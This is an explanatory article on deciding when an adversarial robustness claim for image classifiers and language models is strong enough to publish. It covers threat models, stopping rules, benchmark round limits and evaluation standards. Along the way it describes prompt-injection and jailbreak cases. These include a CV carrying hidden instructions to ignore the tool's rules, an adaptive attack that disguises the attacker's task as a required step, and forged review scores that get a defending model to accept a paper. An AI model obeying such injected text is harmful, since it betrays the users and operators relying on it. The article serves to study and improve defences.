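# When Is an Adversarial Robustness Result Strong Enough to Publish? Stopping Rules and the Reporting of Repeated Attacks

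## What does it mean to claim that a defence is robust?

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning system to keep behaving correctly when someone deliberately tries to make it fail. Research on it developed around image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories, and has since spread to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. Researchers publish attacks, and they also publish defences, which are changes to a model or the system around it meant to make attacks fail. They test a defence by attacking it. If the attacks fail, they eventually stop and report that the defence is robust.

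### Three kinds of attack

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that a model gets it wrong. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, shows one made from a handwritten 7. He changed the brightness of each pixel by at most 0.3, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. People still see a 7, but a simple classifier labels it a 0.

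A jailbreak gets a language model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. Suppose a company trains a chatbot never to use rude words. If the chatbot refuses a user's direct request for a rude word but uses one when asked for a scene with a foul-mouthed pirate, the request for the scene is a jailbreak.

Prompt injection hides instructions in text that a system is meant to process. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's AI tool that scores CVs. One applicant adds hidden text telling the tool to ignore its instructions and approve the CV for interview. The model receives the recruiter's instructions and the applicant's words as one stream of text and may follow either.

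Researchers draw the line between jailbreaks and prompt injections in slightly different places. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) defines a jailbreak as an attack by the user against the model's designer, and a prompt injection as an attack by an outsider against the user. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of prompt injection, defines a jailbreak by its goal and an injection by its mechanism. Under the survey's definition, a user who gets a translation tool to write code has carried out an injection, even though nobody trained the model to refuse to write code. Testers have to decide how to classify such cases beforehand, because the classification determines who the attacker is and what counts as a success.

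### What a claim has to specify

The claim that a defence is robust is too vague to test without a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) argues that without one, the claim is either impossible to falsify or trivially false. It is trivially false if the attacker may change the whole image, for example, because the attacker can then always redraw a 7 as a 0.

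The threat model also limits what counts as a break. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence claimed to withstand alterations up to a certain total size. They say that an attack whose alterations are measured in some other way may teach the field something useful about the defence, but does not refute the claim.

According to Carlini, the strongest claims for image classifiers are statements such as 95% accuracy on MNIST (a standard collection of handwritten digits) when an attacker may change every pixel by up to 0.3. The 95% is the model's robust accuracy, which is the share of test images it still classifies correctly under attack.

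Papers on language models more often report an attack success rate, which depends a good deal on whether it is counted per target or per attempt. Suppose an attacker makes ten attempts on each of 100 targets, succeeding exactly once on 50 of them and never on the rest. The success rate is 50% per target but 5% per attempt.

A low attack success rate may also have nothing to do with the defence. *ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes a platform that pits attacking programs against defending ones, and reports a thirty-round test of a deliberately minimal defence. No attack succeeded, but the defence didn't block any of them, because the model behind it declined all thirty requests on its own.

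Security researchers usually assume that an attacker knows how the defence works and lacks only replaceable secrets such as keys. An attack designed with that knowledge is called an adaptive attack. Testers can instead take the easier option of a static attack set, a list of previously collected attack inputs that they reuse unchanged. The two can give very different results. Nasr and colleagues tested two defences against prompt injection, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. Spotlighting marks untrusted text, for instance with special delimiters, to help the model treat it as data and ignore any instructions in it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The static attacks of a standard benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. One of the texts it found presented the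 attacker's task as a step that the system had to complete before it could do the user's, which repeating the user's request does little to counter.

### Why testing can refute the claim and cannot prove it

To claim that a defence is robust is to claim that no attack within the threat model works, which Carlini and colleagues call a "negative goal". One working attack refutes the claim, but a failed attack shows only that this particular attack doesn't work, and one that nobody has tried may still succeed. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, makes the same point about computer security in general: people can observe that a system is insecure, but no observation shows that an arbitrary system is secure.

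A claim of "95% accurate under attack" allows for some errors, so a single misread digit does not refute it, but an attack that reduces accuracy on the test images to 80% does. That attack also shows that the true robust accuracy on those images is at most 80%. Further attacks can only lower this upper bound or leave it unchanged.

Ordinary accuracy is much easier to measure because it is an average. Researchers draw a few hundred or a few thousand inputs and count the errors. Robustness concerns the worst case. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the definition formally, for a model f and a set A of admissible attacks:

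AdvRobustness(f) = 1 − sup Risk(a, f), with the supremum taken over every attack a in A.

The supremum here is the risk from the most damaging attack available, and random sampling is a bad way to find it. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails on one input in a billion. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. Statistical methods can bound how often such a system fails on random inputs, but an attacker chooses inputs deliberately.

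Finding the worst case therefore requires a search, and a weak search can miss it. Robust accuracy is an average over test images, which sampling estimates well, but for each image the tester must also find the most harmful alteration that the threat model allows.

The number of permitted alterations to a digital image is finite but far too large for a tester to try them all. The same is true of text. Damianakis and Psounis count about 10^250 possible strings of 50 tokens (the word fragments that language models read), assuming a vocabulary of 100,000. They add that a search which makes small changes to known attacks stays close to those attacks, so even a very long search can miss whole families of other attacks.

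Mathematical proof can partly solve this problem. For some specially designed image classifiers, researchers can prove that no alteration below a given size changes the answer on a given set of test images. As Carlini and colleagues point out, such a proof covers only those images, and the computation is often infeasible for ordinary networks, even those of modest size. Proofs also rest on assumptions about what attackers cannot do, and Herley notes that a successful attack can show such an assumption to be wrong. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, reports that many defences still have no theoretical guarantee. The evidence that these defences are robust is that attacks on them have failed.

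NIST cites a theoretical result that if a language model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt will trigger it. If that holds for deployed models, the claim that no prompt works is false before any testing, and a more useful claim is how much effort an attacker needs to find one that does.

Researchers disagree about how much the cost of an attack should matter when judging a defence. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Risk Under Pressure* that real attackers have finite budgets, so a defence succeeds if it makes attacks expensive enough. Nasr and colleagues give their attackers ample computing power because they want to know whether a defence works at all, and they deny that a defence is secure in any deep sense if a cluster of ordinary processors can beat it in a day. Both positions are reasonable if the assumed budget reflects the attacker's resources,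 but it often reflects how long the tester was willing to run the attack. Carlini and colleagues remark that few realistic threat models have an attacker who can run 100 steps of computation but not 1,000.

### What "ten rounds" can mean

Researchers often state the size of a test in rounds, and the word has at least five meanings.

It can mean a step inside an optimiser, a program that gradually improves an attack input. GCG is an attack that appends a short string of tokens to a request. According to Nasr and colleagues, it takes 500 steps to build a 20-token string and sends the model 512 queries at each step, for a total of 256,000 queries.

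More often a round is one attempt. In *CART* (2026), an automated attack system for language models, each round sends one test prompt built from the results of earlier ones. On the platform of Shen and colleagues, a round consists of one attack, the defence's decision, the model's response and a score. The platform can also carry the conversation over from one round to the next, which makes each round a turn in a longer exchange. *VAST* (2026), a test environment for AI agents that carry out attacks, counts each output of the attacking model as a turn, whether or not anyone judges the result.

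A round may also be a whole campaign, meaning one complete run of an attack procedure from a fresh start. An evaluator who runs the same optimiser from ten random starting points has run ten campaigns.

Finally, a round can be a cycle of attack and patch. In *RvB* (2026), an attacking team looks for inputs that get past a filter, and the defending team then updates the filter before the next round begins. The attempts within each round are counted separately.

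Suppose a filter protects the recruiter's tool from hidden instructions, and the tool also answers applicants' questions by chat. A paper reports that the filter "survived ten rounds".

| If a round is | What the attacker did | What survival tells the reader |
|---|---|---|
| an optimiser step | let a program adjust one hidden sentence ten times | almost nothing, since the search had barely begun |
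| an attempt | submitted ten doctored CVs for one vacancy | those ten CVs failed |
| a conversation turn | posed as one applicant and sent ten chat messages | one line of persuasion failed within ten messages |
| a campaign | ran a full attack program ten times from scratch | this program seldom or never beats the filter, though another might |
| an attack-and-patch cycle | attacked ten times, with a repair after each attack | the developers kept repairing; the filter may have failed every time, and nobody may have attacked the final version |

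If each campaign tries a thousand CVs, the attacker in the fourth row has made 10,000 attempts, compared with ten in the second. Even two tests with the same number of steps can differ greatly in effort. Ehghaghi and colleagues measured how much computation attacks needed to succeed on half of their targets. Against one mid-sized model, with a limit of ten steps for each attack, an attack that pastes requests into ready-made templates needed about 23 trillion operations, while GCG needed about 400 trillion.

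### Stopping rules

A stopping rule determines when an evaluation ends, whether researchers fix it in advance or settle it as they go. The simplest rule is a fixed number, such as ten attempts or fifty turns. A fixed amount of time or money works in much the same way. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a weekly contest that the developers of HaloGuard, a filter for language models, run to test it. Outside testers attack the filter for four days, and the developers then spend three days retraining it on the attacks that worked. The attacks end after four days, even if a tester is close to finding a new one.

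Other evaluations stop at the first success. Ehghaghi and colleagues end each trial when an attack works or the attacker has used up its queries. They point out that the success rate alone then can't distinguish a model that fails on the first attempt from one that first fails on the tenth, because the rate is 100% for both. A first-success rule can only end a trial that the attacker has won, so if no attack succeeded, some other rule must have ended the test, and readers need to know which one.

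The remaining kind of rule is to stop when the attack makes no further progress. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of optimiser steps and checking whether the attack succeeds more often. If it doesn't, the original number was probably enough for that attack. This check catches a search that ended too early, but it is less useful when the search is stuck, because extra steps may not improve a stuck search either.

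Many evaluations combine several stopping rules. The platform of Shen and colleagues can stop at a maximum number of rounds, at a chosen attack or defence rate, after a run of consecutive wins, or after a set improvement in the attack rate. It has no automatic test for lack of progress, so the operator must judge that. Its report includes the condition that ended the run, which readers should check, because a test that stops at a chosen defence rate stops when the defence looks good. A recorded stopping reason can still mislead. In *VAST*, the label for an attacking agent that ends its own run also covers an agent whose underlying model refused, on safety grounds, to carry out the attack.

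## What do published standards require of a defence evaluation?

Some of the main published standards for testing defences list errors to avoid, and one provides a ready-made set of attacks. Under the most recent standards, authors should make a serious attempt to break their own defences. None of the main standards sets a number of rounds after which a defence counts as robust.

### The 2019 checklist

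Carlini and colleagues published their guidelines in February 2019, when other researchers were quickly breaking most new defences for image classifiers. They tell evaluators to assume an "infinitely thorough" adversary, who will take as long as necessary to find the best attack. Evaluators must consider what could possibly defeat the defence and show that every attack that might work fails. Running existing attacks with their default settings is not enough, however good the attacks are, because their designers tuned them against earlier defences.

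*Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* (Carlini, 2018), an earlier version of the advice, explains the problem with a cipher that shifts every letter 13 places along the alphabet. Attackers read the messages by shifting the letters back. If the designer changes the shift to 14, the known attack stops working, but the new cipher is no more secure.

The 2019 paper turns its principles into a three-tier checklist. The top tier covers flaws that can invalidate an evaluation. Authors should state a precise threat model, attack the complete defence with attacks adapted to it, release their code and trained model, and report accuracy on unaltered inputs. They should also run sanity tests on their attacks. For example, an attacker who may change every pixel by up to 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, can turn any picture uniformly grey. No classifier can do better than guessing on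 such pictures, so if a defence appears to beat guessing at this limit, something is wrong with the attack.

The middle tier lists pitfalls that affect many but not all defences. Most strong attacks on classifiers follow the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's output. A defence can distort the gradient, deliberately or by accident, so that these attacks fail even though adversarial examples still exist. Carlini and colleagues therefore want authors to try at least one attack that doesn't use gradients. If it succeeds more often than the gradient-based attacks, the authors should suspect that the gradient is misleading, because an attacker with access to the model's internals ought to do better than one without it.

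The bottom tier contains checks that help in special cases, such as trying 10,000 or more random alterations of each image.

Several of the recommendations include numbers, but none of these numbers is a score that a defence must reach to pass. In 2018 Carlini recommended at least 1,000 optimiser steps and ten random starting points. The 2019 paper still mentions ten starting points, which had worked well in earlier research. Using several starting points only makes a single attack search more widely.

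The 2019 paper recommends checking whether additional optimiser steps still help the attack. It no longer gives a general minimum number of steps, because a number that suits one defence may not suit another. On standard photo datasets, gradient-based attacks usually converge within 100 or 1,000 steps. Attacks without access to the model's internals may need more than 100,000 queries, and some researchers have needed a million gradient steps.

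Carlini and colleagues warn that the items on the checklist are "neither necessary nor sufficient". They think some completely ineffective defences would satisfy every item. Adversarial training, one of the strongest defences known at the time, did not satisfy them all. In this method, developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the model to classify them correctly. In the first item on the list, Carlini and colleagues advise readers not to follow the list mindlessly.

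Carlini and colleagues also say that nobody could write a complete list of the experiments an evaluation needs. Even if every author ran every recommended test, they would still want other researchers to attack the defences again. They estimated that for every ten papers proposing new defences, only one set out to re-evaluate existing ones.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found that even researchers who tried to follow the 2019 guidelines could badly overestimate robustness. They blamed the lack of a reliable test that worked without manual tuning for each new defence. They proposed AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that run automatically with fixed settings.

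Most papers at the time relied on an attack called projected gradient descent, or PGD. At each step, PGD changes the image in a direction that increases the model's error, then trims the change if it exceeds the permitted size. Croce and Hein identified two common reasons why PGD fails.

The user has to choose the size of the attack's steps. With most choices, the attack stops making progress after a few steps, however many more the user allows, so Croce and Hein conclude that the number of steps is a misleading measure of an attack's strength. Their version starts with large steps and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check have helped, or if the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best image found so far.

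The other reason is the measure of error that PGD tries to increase. When a model is extremely confident, the gradient of the usual measure becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Multiplying all of a model's output scores by a large constant can cause this without changing a single classification. Croce and Hein propose a measure that such multiplication does not affect:

DLR = −(z_y − max z_i) / (z_1st − z_3rd), with the maximum taken over every class i other than y.

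Here z_y is the model's score for the correct class, and z_1st and z_3rd are its highest and third-highest scores overall. Any constant that multiplies all the scores cancels out. The measure is positive only when the model gets the image wrong, so increasing it pushes the model towards a mistake.

AutoAttack runs the improved PGD once with the usual measure of error, then once for each of nine wrong answers per image, using a version of the new measure that pushes the model towards that answer. It also runs FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer, and Square Attack, which searches at random and needs no gradients. The gradient-based attacks get 100 steps per run, and Square Attack gets 5,000 queries.

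An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it, because different attacks can succeed on different images. If two attacks each break a different half of the test set, either one alone would give a robust accuracy of 50%, but the true figure is zero.

Croce and Hein tested 49 published classifiers that always give the same answer for the same image. For 48 of them, AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the published figure. The gap exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 classifiers and 30 points for eight. One classifier of handwritten digits fell from a reported 64% to zero. For the remaining classifier, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the published figure, which had been obtained with an attack that used 180 restarts and needed much more computation.

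These results show that many authors had stopped too early or attacked badly, but they don't show that AutoAttack finds every weakness. Croce and Hein call it the "minimal test" for a new defence and say it is not the ultimate attack, so they did not mean authors to stop testing when AutoAttack reaches its fixed budget.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard built around AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness. The leaderboard ranks classifiers by robust accuracy under fixed threat models, but has no score above which a classifier counts as robust.

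The leaderboard accepts only classifiers that have usable gradients, always give the same answer for the same image, and don't run an optimisation of their own while classifying. Defences that break these rules often hinder standard attacks without becoming much more robust, and evaluators usually have to design a special attack for each one. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the restrictions may bias the leaderboard, but they prefer reliable scores to a wider choice of entries.

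AutoAttack can overestimate robust accuracy even for defences that meet the rules. It reduced one classifier's robust accuracy from the 52.4% its developers had reported to 18.5%. Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one, and the figure fell to 7.4%. They had reason to look further because Square Attack had already beaten the gradient-based attacks by more than 10 points, which the 2019 checklist treats as a warning sign. AutoAttack now issues a warning whenever Square Attack lowers the result by more than 0.2 points.

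The leaderboard also has a column for the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced. Outside researchers can submit new attacks at any time, so a defence's figure can fall long after publication. The maintainers of RobustBench describe AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as "complementary to each other". They welcome adaptive attacks partly because developers might otherwise design defences that resist AutoAttack but few other attacks. Croce and colleagues add that a good score does not guarantee safety in real use, where attackers may not keep to the small changes that the benchmark allows.

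### Trying to break the defence and failing

In 2025 Nasr and colleagues explained why evaluators of language models had no test as dependable as those for image classifiers. Algorithms such as PGD need little compute and break defences for image classifiers far more effectively than people can. Automated attacks on language models are slower and need a lot of tuning, and human experts often outperform them. Evaluators had therefore resorted to static attack sets or generic attacks with small budgets.

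Nasr and colleagues reject both. Static attack sets are small, so developers can easily produce a defence that blocks the listed attacks and little else, while real attackers will also try unlisted ones. According to Nasr and colleagues, defences with almost no reported successful attacks on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

For a defence to meet the standard Nasr and colleagues set, evaluators must "try as hard as possible to break the defense" and fail. Surviving automated attacks is necessary but not sufficient, and Nasr and colleagues warn developers not to design defences specifically against those attacks.

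Nasr and colleagues recommend that academic authors spend some time attacking their own defence by hand, since the people who designed it are often in the best position to find its weaknesses. They also recommend making the defence as easy as possible for others to attack, for instance by releasing the code and providing a simple way to interact with the defended system. They encourage companies to go further and hire human attackers, and to give them the details of every defence in the system.

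This standard has no pass mark either, and it is hard to apply because it doesn't say how much effort is enough. An author who spent an afternoon on attacks and one who spent three months can both believe they tried as hard as possible. The recommendation to help outsiders partly makes up for this, since they can continue the attack after publication. But this works only if somebody does so, and the 2019 estimate of one re-evaluation paper for every ten new defence papers suggests that many defences would not be re-evaluated for a long time.

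### A protocol with outcomes stated in advance

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol for a newer group of defences. Suppose an AI agent reads a company's email and can make payments, and an attacker sends an email with hidden instructions to transfer money. Many earlier defences tried to make the model recognise and ignore such instructions. The newer ones place separate software between the model and its tools to block any payment that the rules don't allow, even if the model requests it. Developers had mostly tested the newer defences on static attack sets, which had also made the earlier defences look strong.

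Under the protocol, the attacker knows the rules and adapts to them. The attacker may use an optimiser to search for text that gets past the software, disguise where data came from, trick the user into approving a harmful action, or look for indirect ways to leak information. Evaluators measure how often attacks succeed, how much useful work the agent still completes, how often it asks the user for approval, and how much the defence slows it down.

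The protocol sets out beforehand what either outcome would mean. If strong, optimised, adaptive attacks almost never succeed, that is evidence that the newer defences are meaningfully better than the earlier ones. If the newer defences fail as the earlier ones did, the published success rates did not measure security. The protocol doesn't specify how low the success rate must be or how strong the attacks must be.

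Narisetty and colleagues first applied the protocol to Progent, a defence that checks each of an agent's actions against a set of permissions. In their set-up, a language model writes the permissions and can widen them as the agent works. Their adaptive attack targets that model by presenting the malicious action as a routine, already authorised step.

They used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, as the agent, and took their tests from AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for prompt injection. They chose eight user tasks in each of three simulated settings, paired each task with every malicious goal for that setting, and ran the study three times. The table gives the average share of these pairs in which the attack succeeded.

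| Setting | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace (email and calendar) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The workspace results are not evidence for or against Progent, because the attacks there failed even without a defence. In the example examined, the small model read the hidden instructions but only answered the user's question. Without the workspace setting, the three averages are about 39%, 6% and 4%.

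Progent clearly reduced the success of the standard attack. The adaptive result is harder to interpret because the attack designed for Progent did worse on average than the standard one. The top tier of the 2019 checklist includes verifying that adaptive attacks do better than any others, and this result suggests that the adaptive attack was weak. Narisetty and colleagues think that disguising the malicious action as routine may have made the instruction less forceful and the agent less likely to follow it. They accept that the low figure may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence.

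The study's three runs gave similar results, which shows that the measurement is reproducible, but they don't settle the matter because each used the same attack. The authors tried only one handwritten template and did not use an optimiser. A weak attack that fails fits neither of the outcomes they defined in advance, and they describe the result as consistent with their hypothesis but not as establishing it.

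The evaluation also measured how much the defence reduced useful work. Under the standard attack, the agent completed 45% of user tasks without Progent and 27% with it.

### What conferences ask of reviewers

In their 2026 guidance, three leading machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) ask reviewers whether the evidence supports the paper's claims. None of them has a special rule for adversarial robustness or sets a minimum number of attack rounds. The "three rounds" in ICML's instructions are rounds of discussion between authors and reviewers.

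This leaves a lot to the individual reviewer. On ICML's rating scale, a paper with "limited evaluation" can still receive a weak accept, while "weak evaluation" is a reason to reject. The reviewer has to decide which term fits a defence that survived ten attempts. ICLR lets reviewers ask only for limited additional experiments that help validate existing results. A longer run of the same attack would meet that condition more easily than a new adaptive attack that might overturn the paper's main claim.

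Authors who break their own defence may find it hard to publish what they learned. NeurIPS has a category for negative results, but the result must be surprising, and the paper must analyse it in more depth than simply reporting that an experiment did not turn out as hoped.

### Do checklists help?

The main argument for checklists is that they catch errors researchers keep making. Carlini and colleagues included each item because they knew of several broken evaluations where following it would have exposed the flaw. Checklists also help reviewers who don't specialise in attacks. In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) estimated that recent ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences had each received 50 to 100 papers proposing defences, too many for the available qualified reviewers to assess. The AutoAttack results also support standard tests, since the same untuned attacks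 would have corrected nearly all the published figures that Croce and Hein checked.

The main argument against checklists is that authors can satisfy them without attacking the defence effectively. Carlini wrote his essay after he and three colleagues had broken thirteen more defences. All but three of the papers included an adaptive attack, which he regarded as real progress, but the attacks were too weak. Many of the defences only made the gradient harder for attacks to follow. This was a known flaw, and the papers included long arguments that their defences did not have it.

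A reviewer can easily see whether a paper includes an adaptive attack, but needs expertise to judge whether the attack was any good. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) later proposed a test for identifying weak attacks. Without such a test, a checklist is more useful for rejecting papers than for accepting them. A reviewer can point to an important item that was skipped, but an author may complete every item and still have attacked the defence badly.

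Carlini also thinks authors have little incentive to attack their own work well. Someone who has spent six months building a defence gains nothing by breaking it, because the result would be hard to publish. Good attacks also take time and nobody requires them, though he doesn't accuse authors of deliberately running bad tests. He thinks reviewers make this worse by rejecting defences that claim to work only under a narrow threat model. He would like conferences to accept more of these modest papers, because he believes any paper claiming strong results under every threat model is wrong.

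## Why do evaluations stop after a fixed number of rounds?

None of the main standards sets a number of rounds, so researchers who use a fixed number choose it themselves. Their reasons are usually practical. Attacks cost money, papers have deadlines, and results are easier to compare when every attack gets the same number of attempts. Some researchers reuse the number from an earlier paper. Such a limit is informative about the defence only if real attackers would face a similar one, and researchers disagree about when they would.

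### Cost and deadlines

One attempt to attack a language model often takes several model calls, because a second model writes the attack and a third may judge the response. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) staged 945 contests between an attacking and a defending model, with at most 15 attempts in each. The contests averaged 6.6 minutes and together used more than 26,000 model calls and roughly 110 million tokens. Most ended without a successful attack, so doubling the limit would have nearly doubled the computation. Jain and colleagues say they chose 15 because of their computing budget.

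*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) describes a much tighter limit. The evaluators had a library of 30 attacks but allowed only five attempts on each harmful request, because running every attack against every model and defence would have cost too much. They tried the attacks with the best past record first. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with no added defence, the first attack succeeded on 36% of requests, the first three on 69% and the first five on 77%. The evaluators did not try the other 25 attacks on the remaining 23%.

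Evaluations with human attackers are limited by the attackers' time and often by the money available to pay them. Nasr and colleagues offered $20,000 in prizes for their attack competition, which drew more than 500 participants. Some tests also follow a fixed schedule, such as the weekly HaloGuard contest, which gives attackers four days. A conference deadline can also end an evaluation, though authors have little reason to mention it in the paper.

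Running out of money or time is a good reason to stop, but it is not evidence about the defence. *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement*, an essay from the AI Research Center, advises small institutions to test one defined system for one or two risks and limit their claims to what they tested, rather than imitate the scale of the largest tests.

### Comparisons and inherited settings

Fixed limits also make comparisons fairer. An attack that gets 500 attempts may beat one that gets 20 only because it had more chances. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, compared 19 attacks and 15 defences, and gave similar attacks the same number of queries to the target model. For example, attacks that dictate the style of the answer got five queries per harmful request, while attacks in which another language model writes the prompts got 80. Luo and Han justify the limits by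 citing the cost of queries and the risk that a real attacker would be caught. They chose the exact numbers partly so that the queries would divide evenly among the variants of each attack.

Their control test shows how much a limit can matter even without a clever attack. They sent 100 harmful requests in plain words and repeated each one, with the model's answers set to vary randomly. Vicuna, an older open model, complied with 58% of the requests within five queries and 98% within 80. Across six models, the average compliance rate rose from 23% to 37%.

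Luo and Han kept the same query limits when they added defences. This makes the results with and without a defence comparable, but it can also make a defence that only slows an attack look like one that stops it.

In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave eleven attacks up to 100 calls to the target model per harmful request, and later tested one of their own with a limit of 20. They prefer counting calls to measuring total computation, the method Ehghaghi and colleagues use, because outsiders cannot know exactly how much computation a commercial model uses. They report success at every limit up to the maximum because changing the limit can reverse the ranking of two attacks.

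He and colleagues point out that many evaluations keep each attack's original settings. This is a risky way to test a defence. Researchers who propose attacks like to show that their method is quick, and the title of the 2023 paper that introduced the PAIR attack includes the phrase "twenty queries". Twenty queries may be enough to show that an attack works on an undefended model, but a defence needs to hold for as long as an attacker keeps trying, which may be much longer.

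Multi-turn attacks, which build up to a harmful request over a conversation, have the same problem. *MT-JailBench* (2026) compares several of them under their original, generous settings and under a stricter limit. It concludes that the success rates of attacks that depend heavily on resources partly measure how much searching the evaluator allowed.

An evaluation can also inherit its limit from a benchmark. Cisco notes in *proprietary problems* (2026) that three widely used safety benchmarks, HarmBench, AILuminate and TrustLLM, use single-turn attacks by design. Anyone who adopts one unchanged also adopts a limit of one conversation turn. Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested 15 models with single-turn and multi-turn attacks. The two success rates differed by at least 15 percentage points for more than half of the models, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse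 under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*. However, Amazon's three Nova models resisted the multi-turn attacks better than the single-turn ones. If each conversation had opened with the single-turn attack, the multi-turn success rate should have been at least as high as the single-turn rate, so the two tests probably differed in more than length.

### Limits in recent studies

The table gives the limits from six studies published in 2025 and 2026. The numbers are not directly comparable because they count different things.

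| Study | Limit | What it counts | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Budgeted Attack Scheduling* | 5 | attacks tried on one harmful request | cost of running all 30 |
| Luo and Han | 5 to 80 | queries to the target model for one harmful request | query cost, risk of detection, fair comparison |
| Jain and colleagues | 15 | attempts in one contest | computing budget |
| Shen and colleagues | 30 | attacks in one run against one pairing of defence and model | none |
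| He and colleagues | 100 (20 in a later test) | calls to the target model for one harmful request | fair comparison, limits on real services |
| Nasr and colleagues | 800 | queries by the search attack in one scenario | none for the exact number, but they wanted a powerful attacker |

ACEA, the platform of Shen and colleagues, reports whether a run ended because of a round limit or another condition, but that doesn't explain why the operator chose a particular limit. In the published experiments, most runs lasted 30 rounds, while two runs with outside tools lasted 6 and 26.

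A thirty-round result can be unreliable. Shen and colleagues ran the same attacker against the same weak defence and the same model three times, and the attack success rates were 20%, 0% and 20%. Someone who had performed only the second run would have reported no successful attacks, even though the attacker could beat this defence.

### How the limit can decide the result

A benchmark by Jain and colleagues, listed in the ICML 2026 programme, gives the clearest evidence that a limit can determine an evaluation's conclusion. It has 21 scenarios in which a language model does an office task or similar job while an attacker controls part of its input. Jain and colleagues ran every attacker-defender combination of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro five times per scenario.

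In each round of these contests, the attacker writes one text, the defender responds, and a program checks the response against a rule for that scenario. The attacker remembers earlier attempts and responses, but the defender starts each round with no memory of them, as if the attacker had opened a new session. The contest ends at the first successful attack or after 15 rounds.

In one scenario, the defender decides whether a conference should accept a paper whose review scores are too low for acceptance, and the attacker controls the authors' reply to the reviewers. In one contest, Claude, the attacker, added forged "corrected" scores to the reply on the twelfth attempt, and Gemini, the defender, accepted the paper. With a limit of ten rounds, the contest would have counted in Gemini's favour.

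Jain and colleagues worked out what they would have reported if they had stopped earlier. The table gives the share of contests in which the attacker had succeeded by each round, with 315 contests per defender.

| Stopping after | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | All defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| round 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| round 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| round 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
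| round 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| round 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

After one round, attackers had beaten only one of the three models. After 15 rounds, they had beaten each model in at least 25 contests, and the overall success rate was still rising. Jain and colleagues' abstract on the ICML website gives slightly higher success rates after 15 rounds (8.3% to 19.0%) and the same rates after one round (0% to 1%).

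The first-round figures may understate what a single attempt can do, because the attackers had more rounds to follow and might have played differently with only one. The figures also depend on the attacker. Against Claude, another copy of Claude succeeded in 14% of contests within 15 rounds, while GPT-5.4 succeeded in 3%.

The attackers did better with more rounds partly because they learned from their failures. In a separate experiment on three scenarios, attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the defender's responses won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers without this history won none of 36. Both had 15 attempts. By contrast, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports that further adaptive steps did no better than repeating the first step. Repetition still gives the attacker more attempts, so this finding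 casts doubt on that particular adaptive method but does not justify stopping after one attempt.

### Does a limit belong in the threat model?

He et al. argue that a fixed limit is realistic when attackers must go through a commercial service. Such services set quotas and rate limits, and a user who keeps sending attacks may be warned or lose the account. An evaluation with unlimited calls therefore tests the defence against an attacker who could not exist in that setting. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) offers some support for the idea that limits protect models. It reports that limiting the attempts on each harmful goal can make stronger models considerably more robust but does little for weaker ones. Attacks on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, succeeded on every goal within ten attempts.

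Nasr and colleagues, who give their attackers ample computing power, set a much higher standard. They accept that a defence can rely on the amount of computation needed to break it, as encryption does, but only if no attacker could perform that much. A cipher with a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible keys. A machine that tried a trillion keys per second would need about 10^19 years to try them all, which is far more computation than a cluster of processors could do in a day.

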